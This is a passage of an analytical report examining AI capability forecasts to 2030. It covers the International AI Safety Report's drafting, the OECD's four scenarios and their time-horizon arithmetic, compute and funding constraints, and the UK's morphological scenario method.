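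Only one panel member recorded an objection in the interim report. Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland thought the tone "excessively negative" and asked for more on society and human rights. Nobody recorded an objection to the sentence about the three speeds, which a member who expected a plateau and one who expected superhuman AI within years could both accept.

More people were involved in the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups reviewed a combined version. The writers disagree about the future. Sayash Kapoor has argued that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies, while Tom Davidson has studied how AI could abruptly speed up AI research. In such a group, removing a scenario is harder than adding one, because anyone who wants to drop it has to persuade the colleagues who believe in it.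 This favours a wide range of scenarios without probabilities. But the rules neither require that outcome nor ban probabilities, and the chair, Bengio, has the final say over wording. He could have ranked the scenarios or printed the range of probabilities that contributors gave them.

AI companies have also become reviewers of the report. Bengio kept them out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the January 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. These companies know more than anyone about what unreleased systems can do, but they also benefit when investors and governments expect rapid progress. The UK government states that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the 2025 edition.

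The report's precision also depends on the published research it summarises. Researchers had published detailed studies of chips, power and data by 2024, so the early editions give precise figures for compute but describe capability only in qualitative terms. The chapter became more concrete once the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute had produced work it could summarise. Relying on published research also causes a delay. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, a noticeable lag in a field with doubling times of four to seven months. In January 2025, the chair added a signed note outside the main text to cover evidence that had arrived after the deadline.

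A process with more political control would have different faults. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal for how the UN's panel should work, suggested letting an advisory council amend reports' wording by a two-thirds vote, partly to win political support. Two-thirds of the council could then delete a scenario they found inconvenient. The government nominees who advise Bengio have no power to do this.

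## How the OECD built its four scenarios

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed four scenarios for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The *International AI Safety Report* reproduces the scenarios in shortened form. The full paper also includes scores for nine kinds of ability, eight variants, and a calculation of the length of tasks AI systems could complete by mid-2030 in each scenario. The paper is a working paper and does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries.

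### Interviews, foresight methods and review

The OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit drafted the scenarios with colleagues from its AI division, using evidence available up to October 2025. They reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine experts and applied four standard foresight methods: trend analysis, horizon scanning (looking for early signs of change), driver mapping (identifying the forces that advance or hold back a technology) and technology road mapping (setting out the steps by which it could develop). They extrapolated past trends only as a supplement, to make the scenarios more concrete. Hobbs and colleagues do not publish intermediate results such as the driver map, so readers cannot retrace how they got from the evidence to the four scenarios.

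The interviewers asked each expert eight questions, including what peak level of performance AI systems would reliably achieve by 2030 and when, if ever, AI would exceed human performance on most capabilities with little or no human input. The experts expected the fastest gains in mathematics, programming and other well-defined tasks with plenty of good data, and slower gains in robotics, creativity, long-range planning and open-ended social tasks.

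Their expectations for 2030 fell within the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. All of them also thought a wide range of other outcomes plausible. Some included superintelligence by 2030 in that range, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. These expectations are the closest thing to a central case in the OECD's work, but they come from only nine people, and Hobbs and colleagues do not report how many expected each scenario. Bengio and colleagues reproduce the scenarios but not these expectations.

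The OECD chose the nine experts for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. None was listed as affiliated with an AI company or an economics department. This is a weakness because a collapse in investment could stall progress, and roboticists have no special insight into whether investors will keep paying for larger training runs.

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the scenarios. By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members, according to the OECD's summary of a meeting that month. One of its three co-chairs, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, was also one of the nine interviewees. At the meeting, a member suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few capabilities advance dramatically and the rest do not change. The Strategic Foresight Unit also described a forecasting exercise that would collect probabilities from experts and skilled forecasters,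 but the scenarios do not include any probabilities.

### Ten uncertainties on one axis

Hobbs and colleagues discuss ten uncertainties. Six concern methods and abilities, such as whether making models larger will keep improving them and whether AI systems will learn to form lasting memories. The other four concern the supply of computing power and data, the pace of algorithmic discovery, the use of AI in AI development, and wider social and economic conditions.

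Ten uncertainties, each treated as a yes-or-no question, would produce 1,024 combinations. The think tank CFG started from a grid of this kind and pruned it. The OECD instead arranged its scenarios by the overall speed of progress, so nearly everything goes badly for developers when progress stalls and well when it accelerates. Four speeds are easy to remember but leave little room for mixed cases, such as one in which computing power keeps growing while the main training method stops working outside a few subjects.

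That case is plausible. Developers now train models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding the reasoning that leads to correct ones. This works best in mathematics and structured coding, and researchers do not know how well the gains carry over to other fields. Developers have been increasing the computing power used for reasoning training about tenfold a year. Hobbs and colleagues expect that growth to slow around 2026, when reasoning training will use nearly all the available training compute, which grows only about fourfold a year.

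The OECD gives arguments for and against each scenario. The case for acceleration depends heavily on whether AI speeds up AI research, and the cited trials had conflicting results. In randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers completed 26% more tasks when they had coding assistants. Another trial found a 30% improvement in completion time, but one with experienced developers found that they worked about 20% more slowly with AI tools while believing that the tools had made them faster. All of these trials tested assistants from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how much an assistant in 2028 could speed up developers' work.

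The arguments against a stall are stronger. Based on past rates of discovery, some useful algorithmic advances are likely by 2030, and larger models would probably bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing. Progress would stall completely only if both sources of improvement stopped at about the same time.

### Scores on nine capabilities

The OECD describes each scenario using its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI against human abilities on scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human performance. The OECD says more than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years, and it still labels them a beta version.

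| Capability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
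| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition is the ability to check one's own reasoning and to know what one does not know. Robotic intelligence is the ability to act autonomously in a natural environment.

If progress slows, AI gains one level on four of the nine scales. If progress continues, AI scores one level higher than in the slower scenario on seven scales and the same on language and social interaction. An observer in 2030 who judged AI mainly by its conversation could therefore confuse the two scenarios. The difference in how much human help AI needs is easier to see. In the slower scenario, people must define tasks clearly, supply the context and review important decisions. In the faster one, they set a direction and some limits, and the AI system works out the rest.

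Hobbs and colleagues call their scores for 2030 hypothetical, and no formula connects those scores to the task lengths they also project. The scores for "2025" describe AI in late 2024, but the scenario in which progress stalls is meant to hold AI at about its 2025 level. AI progressed rapidly for more than half a year between those two points, so some of the scores for a stall may be too low.

### Eight variants

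The main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at their current speeds relative to one another. Each has two variants in which those relative speeds change.

If progress stalls, AI could still become a better narrow tool for tasks such as proving theorems or supporting medical diagnosis, with problem solving at level 3. Alternatively, developers could build simple agents that monitor their own work, which would raise metacognition to level 3. If progress slows, a breakthrough in robotics could raise both physical scores to level 3, or social interaction could remain at level 2.

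The variants for continued progress are "forgetful AI" and "digital-only AI". In "forgetful AI", memory does not improve, which keeps problem solving and social interaction one level lower because both depend on remembering context. This is the most informative of the eight variants because it shows how one weakness can limit other abilities. In "digital-only AI", the physical scores stay at 2 and vision stays at 3.

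The fastest scenario has two variants. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) scores 5 on all nine capabilities. Superintelligence scores 5 on physical manipulation and robotic intelligence, and above 5 on the other seven.

In every scenario and variant where AI reaches level 5 on any of those seven capabilities, it reaches level 5 on all of them. No variant describes AI that surpasses people in problem solving but still has a poor memory and weak social skills. This is a gap, because the interviewed experts expected AI to advance much faster in mathematics and programming than in other areas, and AI that was superhuman in those fields alone would matter a great deal for cybersecurity and AI research.

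### Four rules for the time horizon

In an annex, Hobbs and colleagues express each scenario as a rule for how the time horizon grows. For software tasks at 80% success, they start from GPT-5's time horizon, which they put at 26 minutes in August 2025. June 2030 is 58 months later.

| Scenario | Successive doubling times in months | Doublings by June 2030 | 80% time horizon in June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
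| Stalls | One doubling, then none | 1 | 52 minutes |
| Slows | 7, 9.1, 11.8, 15.4, 20.0 | 4.8 | 12 hours |
| Continues | 7 every time | 8.3 | 135 hours |
| Accelerates | 7, 6.3, 5.7, 5.1, 4.6 and so on | 16.7 | about 47,000 hours |

The third row is the simplest to check. Dividing 58 months by 7 gives 8.29 doublings, which multiply the horizon by 312, to about 8,100 minutes, or 135 hours.

When the doubling time itself changes, the doublings form a geometric series:

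months needed for *n* doublings = 7 × (*r*^*n* − 1) / (*r* − 1)

where *r* is the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If progress slows, *r* is 1.3. The first four doublings take 43 months and bring the horizon to about seven hours in March 2029. The fifth would take another 20 months, so it is only about three-quarters complete by June 2030. Solving the equation for 58 months gives 4.76 doublings and a horizon of 704 minutes, or just under 12 hours.

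If progress accelerates, *r* is 0.9, so each doubling takes 90% as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. The horizon would be doubling about every five weeks by June 2030 and would become infinite in June 2031.

An infinite time horizon is a coherent idea, since it would mean that an AI system's success no longer depended on how long a task takes a person. The OECD describes AI in this scenario as able to handle tasks "over any time horizon or complexity level". But past data do not support a curve of this shape. METR tested a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, on models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. Acceleration would have to come from something that had barely begun to affect those models, such as AI doing a large share of AI research.

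### Why the rate of acceleration is arbitrary

Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% figure "relatively arbitrary", but the arrival date of their fastest scenario depends heavily on it. That scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each were 3% faster, and by 2037 with no acceleration. No measurement available in October 2025 could show which rate was right.

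The 2027 date matches the moment when the curve becomes infinite, since 7 / 0.3 is about 23 months. The other two dates do not fit this reading, because at 3% the doubling times add up to 233 months, which would put the infinite point in 2045, and a plain exponential never becomes infinite. The dates must therefore refer to some finite level of ability, which the OECD does not state. A level about 20 doublings above the starting 26 minutes fits all three dates and gives autumn 2030 for the 10% case. That level is about 450,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work by one person. Planners should treat these dates as showing how sensitive the projection is to its growth assumptions, because researchers cannot test ability anywhere near that level.

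The 30% figure for slowing progress is just as arbitrary, though it carries no such warning. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, to match the 10% reduction in the accelerating rule, the horizon in June 2030 would be 35 hours instead of 12.

Even if the trend does not change, the OECD's "progress continues" scenario covers a nearly tenfold range. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same pace. Starting from 26 minutes, it would reach about 690 hours in June 2030 at the fast end of that interval and about 70 hours at the slow end.

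### Calendar months and working months

Hobbs and colleagues do not extend their projections past 43,830 minutes, which they describe as roughly one month. They argue that the time horizon stops being a useful indicator beyond that length. Their figure counts all 24 hours of every day in an average calendar month. But a time horizon measures how long people work on a task, and Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, or about 10,000 minutes. The OECD's cutoff is therefore nearly four and a half working months. At a seven-month doubling time, the time horizon would take about 15 months to grow from one working month to that cutoff.

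The OECD's scenario descriptions use the same 24-hour days. If progress stalls, for instance, AI can answer scientific questions that take an expert "1 days". The underlying figure is twice 741 minutes, or about 25 hours, which is three days of work. If progress continues, AI can complete software tasks of 24 days at 50% success. That is eight doublings of GPT-5's 137 minutes, or about 585 hours, and it would take a full-time employee three and a half months. (The annex also gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes, probably a misreading of METR's 2 hours 17 minutes.)

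The written description of the same scenario has AI doing professional tasks that would take a person "roughly a month". This fits the calculation well at 80% success, where 135 hours is about four-fifths of a working month. It is too low at 50% success, because the 24 days in that result are 24-hour days, equal to more than three working months.

The description also includes "high reliability", which neither success rate provides. If the success curve kept the slope it had for GPT-5, a system with an 80% horizon of 135 hours would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of up to about 20 hours, or two and a half days of work. This estimate is rough because Kwa and colleagues could not measure 95% horizons with confidence. A ministry deciding whether AI could take over month-long projects without close supervision should plan around the 20-hour figure.

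The unit also affects how readers understand the "multiple days" that Bengio and colleagues project for 2030. The 135 hours equal between five and six 24-hour days, but about 17 eight-hour working days. A reader who takes "multiple days" to mean most of a working week will expect AI to be far less capable than the trend implies.

For planning, it may be more useful to know when AI will be able to handle tasks of a given length than what length it will handle by a given date. Under the OECD's rules, the 80% horizon for software reaches a working month of 167 hours in early 2029 if progress accelerates, in August 2030 if it continues, and in 2042 if it slows. If progress stalls, the horizon never reaches that length. The dates for the two middle scenarios, which the interviewed experts expected, are more than eleven years apart.

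### The same rules in other fields

The OECD team applied its rules to six other kinds of task, using METR's estimates of how the 50% horizon has grown in each. The doubling times range from 2.5 months for scientific questions to 20 months for driving without human intervention. Software, at seven months, is one of the slower fields, but it has the best data.

Because the rules change the doubling time once per doubling, they affect fast-moving fields much sooner. If progress accelerates, the doubling times for scientific questions start at 2.5 months and add up to only 25 months, so the curve becomes infinite about two years after its starting point. For driving, they add up to 200 months. As a result, the OECD's figure for driving in mid-2030 is one day whether progress continues or accelerates. A real acceleration could instead start in every field at about the same time, for example if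 it came from better AI researchers.

Scientific questions pass the one-month cutoff even in the scenario where progress slows, so the projection cannot distinguish that scenario from the two faster ones. It is also unclear what kind of science question would take an expert a month. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Software projects that take weeks can meet that standard, but it is hard to write an exam question that takes that long.

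In the accelerating scenario, the horizon for controlling a simulated robot arm rises from under two minutes to more than a month, yet the score for physical manipulation is only 4, below human level. Both can be true, because skills learned in simulation often fail in a real kitchen or on a building site. Hobbs and colleagues treat the extrapolations as one input among many, and the written scenario is the better guide here.

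### How far the OECD and the safety report are separate evidence

The OECD interviewed nine experts. One of them, Bengio, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and six others are among its 24 senior advisers: Fredrik Heintz, Nick Jennings, Susan Leavy, Gopal Ramchurn, Stuart Russell and Alvaro Soto. An eighth, Jonas Sandbrink, works at the UK AI Security Institute, which provides part of the report's secretariat. Only Hiroshi Ishiguro, who directs a robotics laboratory at Osaka University, is neither listed as a contributor to the report nor based at an institution that provides its secretariat.

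The OECD paper and the safety report influenced each other. Hobbs and colleagues thank five members of the safety report's team, including both of its lead writers, for discussions and input. The OECD describes its paper as having contributed "empirical foresight" to the safety report. Both documents also rely on METR's time horizons and on the same Epoch AI analysis of whether computing power can keep growing until 2030, so an error in either source would affect both.

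Because the OECD's work and the safety report overlap, their agreement should add less confidence in the four scenarios than two independent endorsements would. Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the scenarios are a sound guide, and considers an expert body twice as likely to endorse them if they are. One endorsement raises her confidence to 67%. A second, fully independent endorsement would raise it to 80%, but one that only repeats the first should leave it at 67%. The overlap is partial, since other reviewers examined each document, but the right figure is much closer to 67% than to 80%.

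The shared membership helps governments discuss both documents in the same terms, and it does not make the scenarios wrong. But an official who wants a second opinion would learn more from the parts of the safety report that do not come from the OECD, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's numerical forecasts.

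## What "if current trends continue" assumes

If the 80% time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, AI systems will complete software tasks of multiple days by 2030. A ministry that plans around this projection assumes that task length measures something useful, that seven months is the right rate, and that compute, data, energy and money can keep growing. It also assumes that more of these inputs will keep producing better systems, that progress in software carries over to other work, and that 80% success is good enough. Official documents attach a caveat to each of these assumptions, often many pages away from the number it qualifies.

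### What task length leaves out

Bengio and colleagues warn that METR's tasks may overstate progress because they lack "messy" features of real work, such as limited resources, incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. Hobbs and colleagues explain that most benchmarks have this fault because designers prefer tasks that a program can score, which excludes work whose success is hard to verify, such as teaching a student or designing a building.

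After its own trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, METR ran a follow-up study, which Bengio and colleagues cite. In it, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Such code would pass an automatic test.

METR's best reply is Kwa and colleagues' finding that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their set but improved on them at a similar pace. If that also holds outside the set, messiness delays when agents reach a given time horizon but doesn't slow the horizon's growth. For example, if real-world mess cuts the horizon to a quarter of its measured length, agents will reach each length two doublings later, or 14 months at one doubling every seven months.

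A longer time horizon may also make no difference to most users. With an 80% success rate, GPT-5 could complete 26-minute coding tasks, while its predecessor GPT-4o could complete only two-minute ones. Yet Hobbs and colleagues report that users who compared answers on the rating site LMArena did not prefer GPT-5. Some of the experts they consulted suggested that few users ask for complex code or expert-level science, and many users disliked GPT-5's reserved tone.

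### Which trend is current

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The institute found that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete with 50% success was doubling roughly every eight months. It calls this "an estimated upper bound", so the true doubling time may be shorter.

The measured trend may be too slow, partly because AISI tested updated versions of some older models but plotted them at their original release dates. This makes the early models look better than they were and flattens the line. AISI also says it may underestimate what models can do, because it does not always build the best tools around them. When it spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions for one model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Such an underestimate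 lowers the whole line, but it changes the slope only if it has grown or shrunk over time.

AISI's trend could also overstate the pace of progress, because it relies on experts' estimates of how long the cyber tasks take people. If the experts overestimated long tasks more than short ones, the calculated doubling time would be too short. Overestimating every task by the same percentage would not affect it.

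AISI soon revised the figure. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an internal estimate from February 2026 of a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they represent a new, faster one. Starting from one-hour tasks, five years of doubling every eight months would lead to tasks of about 180 hours, compared with almost 7,000 hours if the doubling took 4.7 months.

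*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, reports that the 50% time horizon for software rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling roughly every three months. The "current" trend could therefore be a doubling time of three, 4.7, seven or eight months, depending on the tasks and on when the measurement starts. A line fitted to recent models shows a change of pace sooner than one that starts in 2019, but is more easily tilted by a couple of exceptional models.

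### Extrapolating past the longest tasks

Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Part of the historical trend comes from this range, where small gains in ability were enough to double the length of task a system could complete. If ability had kept growing at the same rate after leading systems passed this range, the doublings should have slowed. They have stayed rapid, which suggests that ability has been growing faster. A forecaster who extends the trend to 2030 assumes that this faster growth will continue and that difficulty will keep rising with length in the same way for tasks that take several weeks.

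The seven-month trend reaches tasks of 135 hours in mid-2030, more than eight times the 16 hours beyond which METR distrusts its own measurements. Almost no data exist on tasks that long. METR defends the trend by pointing out that an exponential has fitted the measured range well. That is a good reason to trust the trend for another year or two, but a much weaker reason to trust it for 2030.

### Compute growth of 125-fold or 3,000-fold

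Bengio and colleagues give two figures for compute growth by 2030, which match three and five years of fivefold growth and rest on different evidence. For the larger figure, they cite two analyses by Epoch AI, one of which puts the growth rate at four to five times a year. They use the top of that range. Over five years, fourfold growth would multiply compute by 1,024, compared with 3,125 for fivefold growth.

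The 125-fold figure is attributed to unnamed "forecasts" without a citation. It may come from a third figure in the technical supplement. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that training runs with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would be feasible by 2030. If compute grew fivefold a year after GPT-4, it had grown about 85-fold by the end of 2025. That leaves roughly another 120-fold, which developers would use up in three years at the same rate. On this reading, 125-fold is the growth that physical limits allow, and 3,000-fold is what the trend would produce without those limits.

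The difference matters because the study assumed fourfold annual growth. At that rate, developers would reach 10,000 times GPT-4's compute around the end of 2029, close to when the study projected that power supply would become a constraint. At fivefold growth, they would reach that level a year earlier. Five years of fivefold growth from the end of 2025 would take them to about 260,000 times GPT-4's compute, well above the 100,000 times that Bengio and colleagues think chip production could support. The evidence that growth can continue to 2030 therefore supports a slower trend than the one behind the 3,000-fold figure.

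### Energy, chips, data and money

Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs in 2030 to need between 4 and 16 gigawatts. They judge that new US power infrastructure can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, which covers the lower half of that range. Hobbs and colleagues give a figure of about 6 gigawatts, when all US data centres were using around 20. Developers can reduce the load on any one grid by splitting a run between sites, as Google did for its Gemini Ultra model. Water is a smaller obstacle, because new designs cool the chips in a closed loop.

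A chip factory takes three to five years to build, so developers can't quickly relieve a shortage by adding capacity. A leading company can instead acquire a larger share of existing chips. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. Going from 10% to 40% would supply one year of fourfold growth, but a company that already held 40% could not quadruple its share again.

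Text is closer to running out. The public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality text, and developers already train on datasets approaching that size. Datasets have been growing 2.5-fold a year, a rate that would make them almost 100 times larger after five years. Video could supply that many tokens, but a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph. Developers can also have models generate training data. This works where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, but elsewhere errors may build up from one generation of models to the next.

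Funding is the least certain input. A leading training run costs about $500 million, and Bengio and colleagues project $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. They call the wider investment in AI a bet on uncertain returns, and warn that companies may cut it sharply if revenue disappoints. Engineers can estimate how much power a grid will deliver in 2029, but nobody has a comparable method for estimating how long investors will keep funding AI.

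### From inputs to capability

Developers justify larger training runs with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and compute. According to Bengio and colleagues, these relationships have held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They add that scaling laws are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", and that the laws predict technical measures rather than value to users.

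The technical gains of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were consistent with scaling laws, but OpenAI charged 15 times as much for its output as for GPT-4o's, users did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, and OpenAI later withdrew it. Models can also improve without additional training compute. They abruptly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

A worked case shows how much depends on the inputs. Suppose that investors lose patience and spending on the largest training runs stops growing in January 2028. Until then, compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so their combined effect grows 15-fold while the time horizon doubles every seven months. Afterwards compute grows only as fast as chips become cheaper, which Hobbs and colleagues put at about 30% a year. If efficiency still improves threefold, the combined effect grows 1.3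 × 3 = 3.9-fold. Assuming that each percentage gain in the combined effect continues to lengthen the time horizon by as much as before,

new doubling time = 7 × ln 15 / ln 3.9 ≈ 14 months.

The 80% horizon then rises from 26 minutes in August 2025 to nearly 8 hours in January 2028 and 32 hours, rather than 135 hours, in June 2030. If efficiency gains also fell to 1.5-fold a year because researchers need large experiments to find better methods, the June 2030 horizon would be about 16 hours.

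Even then, the projection of "multiple days" barely holds, since 16 hours is two working days. The projection of an AI system that does month-long projects fails in both versions once investment is lost. The case also attributes about 41% of past progress to efficiency, which is fairly generous given that Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate of 5% to 40% for 2012 to 2023.

### From software to other work

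Bengio and colleagues give a projection for software and say in the same passage that projections for other fields are scarce. Hobbs and colleagues reproduce METR's estimates for seven kinds of task. The last column extends each trend to an eight-hour task.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Time needed to reach 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | Already passed |
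| Mathematics problems | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 6 months |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 13 months |
| Using a computer by sight | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 32 months |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 38 months |
| Driving without intervention | 93 minutes | 20 months | 47 months |
| Controlling a simulated robot | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 48 months |

On current trends, the horizon for scientific questions would grow almost 800-fold in two years and the horizon for driving 2.3-fold. The doubling times in these two fields are not very similar, although AISI says that doubling times in other fields may not match its figure for cybersecurity exactly but "are similar".

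The starting level matters as much as the rate of improvement. In 2025 AI was improving faster at computer use than at software engineering, but it started from computer tasks lasting under two minutes. On current trends, it therefore reaches tasks lasting a full working day more than a year and a half later in computer use than in software engineering. Much office work involves forms, websites and unfamiliar programs, so a department that used the software trend to predict when AI could process benefit claims would probably choose too early a date, unless programmers could give the AI system direct access to the data. All seven kinds of task in the table have results that are fairly easy to score, so the table can't be used to predict progress in negotiation or management.

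### The price of higher reliability

Bengio and colleagues write that an 80% success rate is likely too low for autonomous use in many professional settings, and that reaching a production-ready rate may require innovation. If a job consists of ten such tasks and each must succeed, the job succeeds only about 11% of the time.

METR's success curve for GPT-5 can be used to estimate how long higher reliability would take. If later models' curves have the same slope, the tasks they complete 95% of the time will be about a seventh as long as those they complete 80% of the time. With a seven-month doubling time, models would reach 95% success on tasks of a given length about 19 months after reaching 80%, and 99% about 40 months after reaching 80%. Both delays are rough, as are all estimates at such high success rates.

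The delay matters less where work is quick to check. If an official can tell in an hour whether a week's work is sound, a system that fails one time in five may still save a lot of labour. The delay matters most where an error is serious and hard to spot, as in a tax assessment or a safety inspection.

### What happens to the caveats in summaries

Summaries of official reports usually include general statements of uncertainty, but they often omit the conditions attached to a particular number, such as the success rate or the field.

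Bengio and colleagues say in their executive summary that it is hard to predict whether capabilities will keep improving as quickly as they have. But in their list of key developments, one page earlier, they say that AI agents can now "reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour. The half-hour figure is based on an 80% success rate, which they describe in the chapter on future capability as too low for many professional uses. In that chapter's summary box, they say that the tasks must be "well-scoped" but leave out the success rate.

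AISI's executive summary says that performance "in some areas is doubling every eight months". The body of the report gives that figure for only one area, cybersecurity, where it refers to the length of tasks that models complete with 50% success. Task length can keep doubling, but performance measured as a success rate cannot, since the best models succeed at half of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks and 50% can double only once. The summary later specifies the length of cyber tasks, but omits the 50% success rate and the upper bound. In the introduction, which follows the summary, AISI warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

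The government's publicity varied in how closely it followed AISI's warning. The press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, opens by promising "hard numbers" in place of speculation. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) is closer to the warning, since it describes what AI systems "can and cannot currently do". But AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* promises insights into "the trajectory of AI development", which invites readers to extrapolate.

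GO-Science is the most careful about time horizons in its main text but the least careful in its summary. It calls METR's data a useful signal of progress in "structured, verifiable domains", but says that they do not directly measure messier cognitive work or determine how quickly people adopt AI. It adds that its high-capability scenarios are not simply extrapolated from any single benchmark. But the first key finding in its executive summary is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", with no condition attached. In the supporting explanation, GO-Science says only that gains "could" still come from new ways of integrating AI systems if progress slowed significantly. An official who read only the summaries would conclude that Hobbs and colleagues consider a plateau by 2030 plausible and that GO-Science rules it out.

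## How the UK combines capability with other uncertainties

The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves. A minister who wants to know what will happen to jobs or cybercrime needs more than that, because the same AI could have very different effects depending on who controls it and how widely people use it. The UK Government Office for Science therefore treats capability as one of several uncertainties in its scenarios, each of which describes a whole world in 2030.

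### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

Officials prepared the first set of scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) quickly in 2023, for the Bletchley Park summit. With help from more than 70 experts, they listed 27 uncertainties, such as whether developers would run short of computing power, and grouped them into five broad ones: capability, access to AI systems, safety, level of use, and global cooperation. They wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030 for each of the five. The low extreme for capability was a gradual improvement on systems that respond when asked, and the high extreme was an early form of AGI that could set its own goals.

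Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and dropped combinations that seemed incoherent or particularly implausible, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting.

The checking step comes from general morphological analysis, a method that the astronomer Fritz Zwicky first proposed. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) explains that analysts break a problem into variables and list the possible values of each. They then judge whether each pair of values can coexist, and strike out every combination that contains an incompatible pair.

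Suppose AI progress can slow, continue or take off, access to the best systems can be open or closed, and job losses can be few or many. That gives 12 combinations. An analyst decides that nobody would let the public download a system from the take-off future, and that such a system would necessarily cause many job losses. Each judgement rules out two combinations, but they overlap on one, so nine remain. In eight of them, progress slows or continues. Because of these two debatable judgements, the only take-off combination left has closed access and many job losses.

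Checking values in pairs takes much less work than checking every full combination. Johansen (2018), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, gives the example of six variables with four values each, which produce 4,096 combinations but only 240 pairs. However, the pairwise check can miss contradictions among three values. For example, powerful models that anyone can download, governments that do not cooperate and very few cyberattacks might be compatible in pairs but unlikely together.

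Ritchey distinguishes logical contradictions from combinations that experts judge highly improbable, and nearly all exclusions about AI are of the second type. These exclusions have a large effect when each uncertainty has only two outcomes, because rejecting one pair of outcomes removes a quarter of the combinations. Rejecting four pairs can cut 32 combinations to 13.

The UK chose its five scenarios in 2023 through a vote that favoured variety, and they differ from the five that experts found most coherent. The Government Office for Science reports that experts thought low capability fitted best with open access and poor safety, but "AI Disappoints", the scenario with the lowest capability, has tightly controlled access and good safety. Favouring variety is reasonable when scenarios are meant to stretch people's thinking, but it makes a scenario's inclusion weak evidence that its parts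 belong together.

*Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* proposes an algorithm for this step. The algorithm finds the smallest number of highly consistent combinations that together include every level of every uncertainty. The 2023 scenarios would not have met this requirement, because none scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation. The team had left out largely favourable futures because most experts thought good outcomes would require government action.

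### The 2026 scenarios

For the June 2026 update, GO-Science separated job losses from level of use, because a firm can use AI heavily without cutting jobs. This gave six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. In the table below, higher scores mean more capable AI, more open access, better security, wider use, more job losses and more cooperation. Numbers in brackets are scores for the most similar 2023 scenario, which had no separate score for jobs.

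| 2026 scenario | 2023 counterpart | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 (1) | 3 (1) | 4 (4) | 1 (2) | 1 | 3 (3) |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 3 | 2 (2) |
| Augmented Growth | New | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 (4) | 1 (1) | 4 (5) | 5 (3) | 4 | 1 (1) |
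| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 (5) | 2 (1) | 1 (4) | 4 (5) | 5 | 1 (2) |

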